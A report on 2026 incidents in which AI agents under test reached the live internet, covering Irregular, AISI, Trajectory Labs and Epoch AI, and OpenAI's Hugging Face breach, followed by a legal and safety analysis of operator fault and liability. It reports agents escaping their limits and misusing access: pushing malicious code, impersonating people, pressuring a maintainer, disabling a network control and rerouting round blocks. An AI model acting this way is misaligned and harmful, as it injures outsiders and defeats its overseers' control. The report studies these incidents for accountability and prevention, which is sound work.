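Google's cases happened in May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). Irregular told Google about them in late July, and The Wall Street Journal made them public in September. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, as saying that the model treated the websites as part of the test and stopped in all three cases, but it had already gained access by then. The headline's "broke out" is misleading, because Google, too, attributes the internet access to a fault in the test environment.

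| Laboratory | Outside organisations it reports | Its account of the model's behaviour | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | One of three models stopped after judging the target real | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 1 | Mistook a real website for part of the simulation | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | Exploited a flaw in an outside service | 5 August |
| Google | 3 | Stopped in all three cases | September |

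These add up to eight organisations, but the true number may be lower, because Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same real domain.

Irregular does not dispute that it played the main part in this. It writes that its environments unintentionally had internet access and that its engineers chose the fictional name. They normally check whether a name belongs to a real company, but this domain was not widely known and they missed it. Irregular has since switched off the affected test. It plans to recheck names before each run, review more of the models' actions by hand and agree each test's set-up with the customer in writing.

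It is harder to accept Irregular's claim that everything came from a single test scenario and that the later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and TechCentral.ie reports that Google's model attacked three real companies whose names matched fictional ones. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also finds three explanations of the name clash in Irregular's post: a human oversight, an obscure domain that a check could easily miss, and the possibility that somebody may register a name after a test is designed. Rechecking names before each run would mainly help with the last.

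Irregular says in its post that the affected outsiders were told, although The Record criticises the company for not saying whether it had notified them. The post gives no dates or total. Irregular also says it waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's cases were still unknown to the public when the post appeared in August.

### How one error reached four laboratories

Suppose that any test environment has a 5 per cent chance of being connected to the internet by mistake. If four laboratories each build their own and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are exposed is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. If all four use one contractor's environment, that chance is 1 in 20. Sharing doesn't raise the average number of exposed laboratories, which is 0.2 in both cases, but it means that a single mistake exposes all four.

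A specialist contractor may well make fewer errors than a laboratory would, but customers who trust a specialist are less likely to check its work. They may also take competitors' use of the same contractor as evidence that someone has already checked. Each laboratory sees only its own runs, so a single strange transcript might look like a freak event to Anthropic or Google. If the same event occurred at several customers, only Irregular was in a position to see the pattern.

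An advantage of sharing a contractor is that one repair protects every customer once somebody finds the error. Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days after Anthropic's formal notice. If either company had noticed the first incident in April and Irregular had warned its other customers as quickly, Google's models would probably not have broken into three companies in May. A laboratory's contract can require such warnings and give the laboratory the right to test the contractor's network itself.

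### The UK institute's test on the live internet

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to compare a new simulated network with one it already used. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total, with the developers' hacking classifiers switched off. It also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

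The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. In the terms of AISI's sandboxing toolkit, the setup had host isolation but no network isolation, so it protected only the institute. The agents' instructions only partly made up for the missing network isolation. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

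Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured a maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
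|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows differ greatly, but the runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity by Mythos 5 and later runs could pick up what earlier ones had left behind. Forty-four runs across five models are also too few to show that those models are safe.

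AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says that some actions had a limited effect. Harm was limited largely because outsiders were careful. A diagram from the institute's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that a suspicious outsider tested the malicious code in a sandbox, so the agent briefly had access only to that sandbox. The institute concedes that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

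AISI had assessed the risk of internet access only for earlier, weaker models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Some prompts also contained errors that made agents believe they could not solve the task within its limits. These errors don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because in other runs agents had everything they needed and still went beyond the task. Willison was most surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing in these tests. The institute says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which means the agents instructed to hack had fewer network restrictions than the agents in those evaluations.

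The agent's unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the test itself. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert depended on an unusual type of traffic, so an agent that used only ordinary web connections might have continued for longer.

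AISI worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It is now building network controls and live monitoring into its hacking tests, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It is also checking that tasks are solvable and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. The Record compares AISI's report favourably with Irregular's because AISI named the models, counted the actions, gave times and committed to an independent review.

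### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would take unauthorised actions if their task was impossible. It asked them for the official answers to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist. It also told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, there were ten problems, and the agents could visit the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark.

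Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch could not confirm this independently, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which traces the story to material published by both organisations.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private test records, TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports. Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, which may be a total for the whole experiment. Epoch noticed the activity and set up a decoy and a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests, more than three a second. They also sent 487 messages, some under the names of real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it read the transcripts, and it warned Epoch the next morning.

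Trajectory Labs had not asked for Epoch's permission. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company admits this was an error and that it had too few protections. The company had never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity, which suggests that it had not assessed its own experiment as a hacking test. But the experiment was meant to provoke unauthorised behaviour, and the only website named in the task belonged to someone else.

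After the first warning, the two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website. This would have protected Epoch if the agents had been unable to reach the internet, but they still could. On 23 October, some of them recognised that the site was a copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs then blocked one route at a time, and agents found others. Cutting the connection altogether would have been safer, since the company already knew what these agents did when they could reach the site.

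Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments with live access from 26 October. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first incident.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents. In the Trajectory Labs experiment, the agents attacked Epoch even though the built-in protections of Google's service were switched on. This weakens Anthropic's claim but does not refute it, because the safeguards in the experiment were Google's, not Anthropic's.

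### Realism and the risk to outsiders

Irregular argues for live tests because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. A developer who relies on an offline test might release the model with weak safeguards, and outsiders would then suffer from real attacks. Live tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. AISI says it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

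The outsiders in these tests, however, had not agreed to take part, and they could not prepare or refuse. The laboratory decides how much risk to take and gets the results, while outsiders bear part of any harm. The laboratory therefore has too little reason to keep the risk small, even if its staff all mean well.

The benefit of an internet connection also depends on its purpose. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, which did not require them to create accounts, send messages or publish code. The institute could have copied a large collection of tools into the test network beforehand. An agent might then have lacked a tool that nobody had thought to include and scored somewhat too low, but that seems a small loss in an exercise meant to compare two simulated networks. The live results are also difficult to interpret, because AISI cannot be certain when the agents understood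 that their actions affected real people.

A general ban on live tests would probably go too far, since some questions may be answerable only with a live test. But the operator should have to show that a particular question requires an internet connection. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asks for federal testing standards and containment requirements. A standard that covered only misconfigurations would not apply to the AISI and Trajectory Labs tests, because their networks worked as intended.

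### Simulated networks and consenting targets

Testers can simulate the outside world in addition to the target. The test network could include a private software registry, a copy of a code-sharing site with simulated maintainers, and ordinary websites for the agent to read. The malicious package and the invented reviewers would then have harmed nobody, and the testers could still have studied them. Building all this takes work, and anything left out makes the simulation less realistic.

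Agents may also recognise a simulation and behave differently. Some of Trajectory Labs' agents noticed that Epoch's website was a copy. But Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, so a live connection does not guarantee realistic behaviour.

Trajectory Labs later tested agents in an environment with no network, where a fake control appeared to block the connection. According to TecnoAndroid, the agents tried to disable the control and succeeded in all three complete runs. Three runs is a small sample, but the test addressed the company's original question, whether agents with an impossible task will do unauthorised things, without involving anyone's website.

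Testers can easily avoid name clashes with real companies by using one of the few address endings that internet standards reserve for testing, since no company can own a site under them. If these would look too artificial to the model, the tester can buy the fictional company's address, so that an agent that leaves the test environment reaches the tester's own server. Neither measure would have stopped the research model that scanned 9,000 other targets, so the tester still has to close off the network.

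If a test needs a real target, the operator can ask for permission. Companies already hire human testers to attack their systems under agreements that specify what the testers may touch. Such an agreement gives consent only for the parties who made it. Epoch could permit attacks on its own website but not on other services the agents might use along the way, and a company cannot easily consent for customers whose data it holds. The network should therefore allow connections only to the consenting target, and the target should hold only invented data.

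The agents behaved no better in the experiments that Epoch had agreed to in advance. They sent Epoch's decoy more than 65,000 requests and again posed as other people.

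## How can negligence be told from deliberate risk-taking?

To tell negligence from deliberate risk-taking, an investigator has to find out what particular people knew about the danger and what they then decided. Trajectory Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected their agents to the internet on purpose, while Anthropic did not know that its agents were online. That difference alone does not show that Anthropic was careless and the other two took a deliberate risk, because someone can open a connection on purpose without thinking about what an agent might do with it.

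### Degrees of fault in American law

Two works of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, contain useful definitions. The *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes that many American states have drawn on. The Restatements of Torts summarise the law on compensation for harm.

Under the Code, people act purposely if they want a result, and knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. In everyday terms, both are intentional. People act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should be aware of such a risk but aren't. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved.

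Negligence is easier to establish in a claim for compensation than in a criminal case. *Breach of Duty*, part of an open-access casebook on H2O, quotes the third Restatement, which defines negligence as failing to exercise reasonable care in the circumstances. The main factors are how likely and severe the foreseeable harm was and how burdensome the precautions would have been. Another H2O casebook explains that criminal law generally sets a higher bar because it can be unjust to punish people for what they should have noticed.

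An honest error is harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the online shop's agent deletes the customers' records with a token that the programmer gave it. If she had checked what the token permitted but the provider's documentation was wrong, she made an honest error. If she never checked, she was negligent. If a colleague had warned her that the token could delete the records and she used it anyway to save ten minutes, she was reckless. If she wanted the records gone, she acted intentionally. The agent's action and the lost data are the same in every case, so an investigator can't tell from the damage how much she was at fault.

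Taking a known risk is not always wrong. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the *Model Penal Code*'s drafters, who thought that a person with a proper purpose could create even a substantial risk without being reckless. Their example is a surgeon who performs an operation that may kill the patient because the patient has no safer option. A laboratory can make a similar argument for testing a dangerous model before release if it had no safer way to learn the same thing.

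The border between negligence and recklessness is less clear than these definitions suggest. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* quotes the second Restatement, whose definition also covers people who only had "reason to know" the facts that made their conduct dangerous. An operator who overlooked an obvious danger might therefore be reckless in a claim for compensation but only negligent under the Code. Rapp writes in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have failed to interpret recklessness precisely for two hundred years. To keep the two terms apart, this report uses "reckless" in discussing the cases below only where somebody knew of the risk.

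Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't. Staff who strongly suspect that a sandbox is online and leave it untested to avoid finding out are therefore in much the same position as staff who know.

### Errors, violations and drift

People who study accidents draw some of the same distinctions in order to prevent future accidents. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separated errors from violations. An error is unintended. It may be a slip or lapse in carrying out a sound plan, or a mistake in the plan itself. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, usually by someone who means no harm. Shlegeris had a lapse when he forgot that his agent was still running, and Irregular made a mistake when it gave a fictional company the name of a real one.

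Breaking a rule can be fairly innocent if the rule makes the job impossible, and someone can be seriously at fault without breaking any rule. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for pausing runs only after the Hugging Face incident, so the staff who let the test continue on 27 June may not have broken any rule.

Reason and the safety consultant David Marx later promoted the idea of a "just culture". In Marx's version, an organisation supports people who make honest errors, coaches those who have slipped into taking a risk they no longer notice, and punishes those who consciously take an unjustifiable risk. Reason recommends asking whether a colleague with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the person who happened to be on duty will not prevent it from happening again. If most of OpenAI's on-call staff would also have let the test continue,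 the fault is mainly in their training and instructions.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process that is harder to classify, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they had more reason to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and they approved the next flight through the proper procedures. They knew about the damage but had stopped seeing how dangerous it was, so it is hard to say whether they knew the risk they were taking.

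AISI's case partly fits this pattern. AISI had judged live internet access acceptable for weaker models and kept allowing it as more capable ones arrived. The pattern fits OpenAI's case less well. Normalisation requires the same people to see a problem repeatedly and get used to it. OpenAI staff saw agents using the message board in May and again in June, but those who responded in June may not have known about what happened in May.

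### The Hand formula

A known risk may be reasonable or unreasonable, and so may an overlooked one. The usual way to decide goes back to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo, and the worker who should have been on board was ashore. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone there, Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Care is lacking if

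B < P × L

Suppose the shop's programmer needs an hour, worth £50, to replace a broad token with a narrow one. With the broad token, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping the customer database, which would cost £200,000. The expected loss is £200, so she is careless if she doesn't spend the £50. A consultant then offers to check her work for £1,000, which would remove a remaining risk of 1 in 20,000. Removing that risk is worth only £10, so she can reasonably decline. She has to compare the cost of each precaution with the risk it removes, not with the total risk.

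Now suppose the shop would bear only £20,000 of the loss and its customers would bear £180,000. If she counts only the shop's share, the expected loss is £20, and skipping the £50 precaution looks sensible. The formula requires her to count the customers' share too.

The probability is usually the least certain number, so she can calculate how high it would have to be to justify the narrow token. The token is worthwhile if *P* is above *B/L*, or £50 divided by £200,000, which is 1 in 4,000. By the 3/*n* rule for clean pilots, she would need about 12,000 independent runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. She has done far fewer, so she should switch to the narrow token.

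Perry (2024) objects that the traditional test ignores the harm a precaution can do to third parties. In his example, slowing a bus costs the driver $50 and reduces the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, so failing to slow down is unreasonable. But if the passengers are medical practitioners on their way to a hospital, the delay also costs $480 in lost medical services. The full cost of slowing down is then $530, which exceeds the $500 benefit.

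A laboratory could argue that delaying a safety test also leaves the public less protected. This argument deserves weight if the laboratory can say which decision depended on the result. OpenAI reports that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a prototype it did not intend to release. Pausing its tests would therefore probably have delayed few safeguards for customers, although the same tests also covered GPT-5.6 Sol. The emergency limits of 20 July did not take long to impose either, so an earlier lockdown would mainly have interrupted research.

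Some losses, such as damage to Shambaugh's reputation or days of attacks on a website by strangers' agents, don't fit the formula because nobody can reliably price them. An operator can still ask whether the burden of a precaution was small compared with any plausible value of the loss.

### Why common practice is not a defence

Operators often defend themselves by saying that everyone in their field did the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey after missing weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter, because they had no working radio receivers. Few tugs carried receivers at the time, but Hand held the owners responsible because a receiver was cheap and available. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

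Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, because many people in a trade have usually thought about the same problem, but it isn't conclusive. For example, a laboratory can't excuse leaving a network unchecked by pointing out that three competitors hired the same contractor.

The case favours operators in one respect, since it faults only the omission of precautions that already exist and work, as radio receivers did. An operator can check a sandbox in seconds, with existing tools, by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. No sandbox exists that rules out escape through an undiscovered flaw, so an operator isn't negligent just for lacking one, though it may be negligent for running a dangerous test that would need one to be safe.

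### Four questions to ask about an incident

The legal and safety distinctions can be combined into a short test.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the operator know of the risk? | Alerts, staff messages, earlier incidents |
| Did someone choose to go on? | Written risk acceptances, on-call notes, configuration history |
| Was the choice reasonable, given the cost of precautions? | Budgets, deadlines, rejected proposals, the time a later repair took |
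| Who bore the loss? | The agent's logs, the victims' own records, any consent they gave |

If nobody knew of the risk, the operator was negligent if a reasonable operator would have found out, and otherwise made an honest error. If somebody knew and chose to go on, the operator took a deliberate risk. Taking it was justified if the available precautions would have been a greater burden than the harm they could be expected to prevent, and reckless if clearly unjustified. A person who saw the risk but misjudged it by a modest margin was probably only negligent.

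Who bears the loss matters because people are entitled to risk their own property much more freely than other people's. Consent matters for the same reason. Epoch AI's agreement to let agents attack its website made the risk to Epoch easier to justify, but not the risk to anyone else the agents might reach.

The "someone" who chose to go on has to be a person. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents on OpenAI's message board several "civilizations", and critics complained that this drew attention away from the company's responsibility. The agents' reasoning helps explain the attack, but the test applies to the people who launched the agents, saw the alerts and restarted the runs.

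Choosing an action is also different from choosing its consequences. *Intent and Recklessness in Tort* warns against tying legal intent too closely to tangible harm, since people can intend other things. Trajectory Labs intended its agents to be able to visit Epoch's website, but nothing suggests it wanted them to hunt for administrators' passwords.

A configuration history records who opened a connection and when, but not whether that person understood the danger. An alert shows that a warning existed, though perhaps nobody read it. Staff messages are the best evidence of what people thought, but they are the records outsiders are least likely to see.

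A failure can look more serious if someone knowingly took the risk to save money. In a care facility case quoted by Justia, a California appeal court held that a jury may see knowingly breaking staffing rules to cut costs as "qualitatively different than simple negligence". Similarly, a message in which a manager refused to pay for monitoring an AI agent would be stronger evidence of deliberate risk-taking than the missing monitor alone.

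Earlier incidents show what an operator could have foreseen. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and internal information to it. By that summer, none of these companies could plausibly claim that an agent leaving its sandbox was a new idea. The report is weaker evidence about any one engineer, who may never have read it.

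A written risk acceptance, in which a named person accepts the risk that remains, is often the clearest evidence that a choice was deliberate. This gives operators a reason to write nothing, so that they can later claim they did not know about the danger. Investigators can weaken this incentive by treating the lack of any assessment as a failure of care in itself, at least for high-risk tests. A good record can also help an operator, because it may show that he had sound reasons for going ahead.

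### Who should collect the evidence

Ezell and colleagues propose a method for tracing the causes of an agent incident. They sort causes into how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task, and flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. To test these explanations, investigators need the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the agent's tools, including how it got access to them. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete ones for investigators.

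What anyone can prove can depend on how long companies keep logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept its users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If it had applied the same limit to its test transcripts, it would have lost the evidence of the April incidents, which were discovered only after at least 12 weeks. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one.

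Their list of records is better for explaining the agent than for judging the operator, because it includes prompts, reasoning and change logs but no staff messages, budgets or risk acceptances. The aviation accident classification system they partly drew on goes further. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the influence of the organisation. An investigation into fault has to examine supervision and the organisation.

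On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wants independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigation of the most serious ones. The investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

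For this, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It would also help to remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. This compromise is sensible because a company may restart its tests within days.

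Most of METR's questions are about why the model misbehaved, but the staff interviews could also show who knew of the danger. The investigation that OpenAI then allowed was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's response, where the evidence of fault would be. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Anthropic has since formally asked METR to investigate its incidents, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

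A company that invites investigators can decide what they may look at. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune concludes that a regulator should have the power to make AI companies hand over evidence. This argument is very strong for questions of fault, because a company has little reason to volunteer messages showing that it ignored a warning. Prosecutors can already demand some records, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

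Compulsion has its own problems. Ezell and colleagues point out that regulators may lack the technical expertise to investigate incidents in depth, and that confidential findings may never lead to public accountability. A regulator could hire specialists such as METR's researchers and publish the parts of the findings that reveal no secrets. Legislators have at least begun to draw on this expertise. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists testimony about agent incidents that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September.

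Investigators also need records that the agents could not have changed. In October, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Staff messages and on-call notes are valuable because they usually come from systems outside the test, so they can confirm when people saw an alert even if an agent has tampered with its own transcript.

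### Provisional readings of seven cases

These readings are judgements about conduct, not about legal liability, and most of them depend on what the operators have said about themselves.

| Case | Provisional reading | Fact it rests on | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | A lapse, then deliberate risk-taking with his own property | He saw what the agent was doing to his computer and let it continue | Whether anyone else depended on his network |
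| Replit | Negligence by the company | Its agent worked directly on a customer's live data | Whether earlier customers had reported similar deletions |
| OpenClaw (MJ Rathbun) | Deliberate risk-taking, reckless once the attack was public | The operator left the agent running for six more days | When he read the attack, and whether he had ordered it |
| OpenAI | Negligence, possibly recklessness | On 27 June staff saw agents moving through the network and let the test continue | Why they did so, and whether they knew of the internet access in May |
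| Anthropic | Negligence, shared with Irregular | Anthropic told its models they were offline, and neither company found the open connection for months | Whether anyone noticed signs of it before July |
| UK institute (AISI) | Negligence | It relied on a risk assessment for weaker models | Whether managers had rejected a proposal to update it |
| Trajectory Labs | Deliberate risk-taking, reckless after the first incident | Its agents were still online three days after they first attacked Epoch's website | What Epoch knew about the connection when it agreed to continue |

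None of the seven cases looks like a justified deliberate risk, partly because people investigate tests that went wrong. If an operator weighs a danger properly and goes ahead, and nothing happens, the case will rarely become public.

Shlegeris's decision is the easiest to excuse because the computer was his. It would have been much harder to defend if the computer had held a colleague's only copy of some research.

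Lemkin may bear some of the responsibility in the Replit case. If he realised before the deletion that he could not enforce his code freeze, he knowingly risked his own data, though he could still expect the company to keep experimental changes away from live records. MJ Rathbun's operator had less excuse, because the agent's victim was a stranger and the operator only told the agent to behave more professionally when he could have switched it off.

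Anthropic and AISI both seem negligent, but for different reasons. Anthropic did not know there was a connection and had not checked. AISI knew about the connection but had not properly considered what newer models might do with it. The timing counts against AISI, because OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and AISI's agents did not begin their unsanctioned actions until 25 July. The news should have prompted a new assessment in those few days. If a member of staff raised the risk and a manager decided to carry on anyway, the case would be closer to recklessness.

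Trajectory Labs might say that, before the first incident, on 20 October, it had not expected its agents to attack a website they were allowed to visit, although it had designed the experiment to provoke unauthorised behaviour. After that day, it knew what these agents would do. Epoch's agreement to continue with a local copy would excuse the company only if Epoch understood that the agents could still reach the real site.

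OpenAI's case is the hardest to classify. To show recklessness, an investigator would need to find someone who understood that the agents might harm outsiders and let them continue without a good reason. Someone who knew both that agents had reached the internet in May and that hacking agents were moving through the company's network in June would have known most of what was needed to foresee an attack on another organisation. OpenAI has not shown whether anyone knew both. Negligence is easier to prove, because a company that runs hacking agents should make sure that the same person learns both facts.

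### Hindsight

Once people know that an accident happened, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) with a story about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of the participants who judged the decision beforehand wanted the precaution. More than half of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent to go without it.

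Hindsight is a serious problem for every reading in the table. OpenAI's timeline, for instance, starts on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the package service. That looks like the beginning of a conspiracy to a reader who knows what happened next. At the time it was one stray file in a service that allowed agents to write files, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for missing it.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias, though not remove it completely, by relying on records made before the outcome and reconstructing what each person could have known on each date. They might also give the file to an experienced engineer without revealing the outcome, and ask what she would have done.

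Some warnings were clear without hindsight. The sandbox was meant to keep agents apart and offline, so staff who saw agents communicating and using the internet in May were already seeing it fail, even if they couldn't foresee the Hugging Face incident. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* makes this point by distinguishing between failing to notice such behaviour, which its author can understand, and seeing it but dismissing it.

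Later repairs can mislead in the same way. Replit separated development data from live data after Lemkin's loss, which shows that the separation was possible but not that Replit had been careless to omit it. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make repairs. A repair is better evidence of how burdensome the precaution would have been.

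### Knowledge spread across an organisation

In a large company, several people may each know one part of a dangerous situation, and each part may look harmless on its own. In early July, for instance, OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know what on-call staff had learned about the message board. The company says new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and may need expertise from several teams. A warning could plausibly get lost this way, because a security engineer may see harmless traffic where an alignment researcher would see agents cooperating without permission.

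One response, which some American courts have adopted, is to add up what all the employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. This stops a company from benefiting from its own confusion, but it can also produce a "deliberate" risk that no one considered. It seems more accurate to judge each person by what they knew, and the company by how well it brought that knowledge together. On this approach, scattered knowledge usually points to negligence by the organisation, and an investigator who alleges recklessness has to find someone who knew enough to recognise the risk.

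One objection is that this rewards companies for keeping their teams ignorant. A company that separates teams to protect trade secrets may gain an excuse by accident, and a cynical company could separate them to get one. The rule about awareness of a high probability helps with the cynical company, because managers who arrange not to hear bad news generally suspect that there is some. Other companies should be expected to have a working channel for warnings. Once OpenAI's planned escalation rules are in force, a lost warning will be harder to excuse, because somebody will have had a duty to pass it on.

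### Blameless reviews

Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews after a failure, in which staff explain what happened without fear of punishment. The person who advised against stopping OpenAI's test on 27 June is probably the best witness to why it continued, but is unlikely to speak freely if the answer could end their career. People who expect punishment also report fewer near misses, which can warn an organisation of a problem before it causes harm.

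Critics worry that such reviews hide responsibility. If every failure is blamed on "the process", nobody has to ask who designed the process, refused the money for a monitor or set the deadline. Leaders benefit most, since their decisions are further from the accident and easier to describe as circumstances.

Aviation shows that encouraging candour can be partly separated from holding people liable. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA generally avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of crashes without assigning legal blame. Its conclusions can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the facts it collects can. Witnesses therefore have some reason to be candid, and injured people can still bring a claim.

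AI companies could copy much of this. A review could leave out the names of junior staff but keep their roles, the times and what each of them knew. It could protect someone who misread an alert, but not a manager who understood the danger to outsiders and accepted it to save time. The company would still be responsible for the harm. Ezell and colleagues note that the current legal position discourages openness, because organisations don't know how far a detailed report might expose them to liability.

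OpenAI's August report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company was then still separately reviewing how its staff responded to warnings. Its response also involved outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them. This is normal after a serious breach, but communications with lawyers are often confidential even in court. The reasons for the 27 June decision may already be recorded in a document that no outsider will be allowed to read.

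## Who is legally answerable when an agent test harms outsiders?

By late November 2026, no court had publicly ruled on who is legally responsible for what an escaped test agent does. Anthropic warns that the question is legally open, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. An operator's carelessness is not always a crime, and victims may have no claim for compensation even when their grievance is legitimate.

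A civil claim for negligence fits these incidents better than a prosecution for hacking. Most hacking laws require that someone meant to get into another person's computer, while a negligence claim requires only a lack of reasonable care. It is harder to determine which losses the victim can recover through a negligence claim.

### Intentional access under American federal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. OpenAI's agents obtained information from Hugging Face's servers without authorisation, but a court can't convict an agent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to happen. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but a prosecutor would have to find an employee with the required intent.

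The Act also punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest that a prosecutor could use this offence by arguing that it is reckless to run a hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so proof that OpenAI was reckless about an escape would not be sufficient.

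One of their precedents, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same weakness. A car owner claimed that a remote software update had damaged his car, and the court let the claim proceed although Porsche had not intended the damage. But Porsche had chosen to send the update, whereas OpenAI did not choose to send its agents to Hugging Face.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think this creates new risks for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. The order may make prosecutions more likely, but only Congress can remove the requirement of intent.

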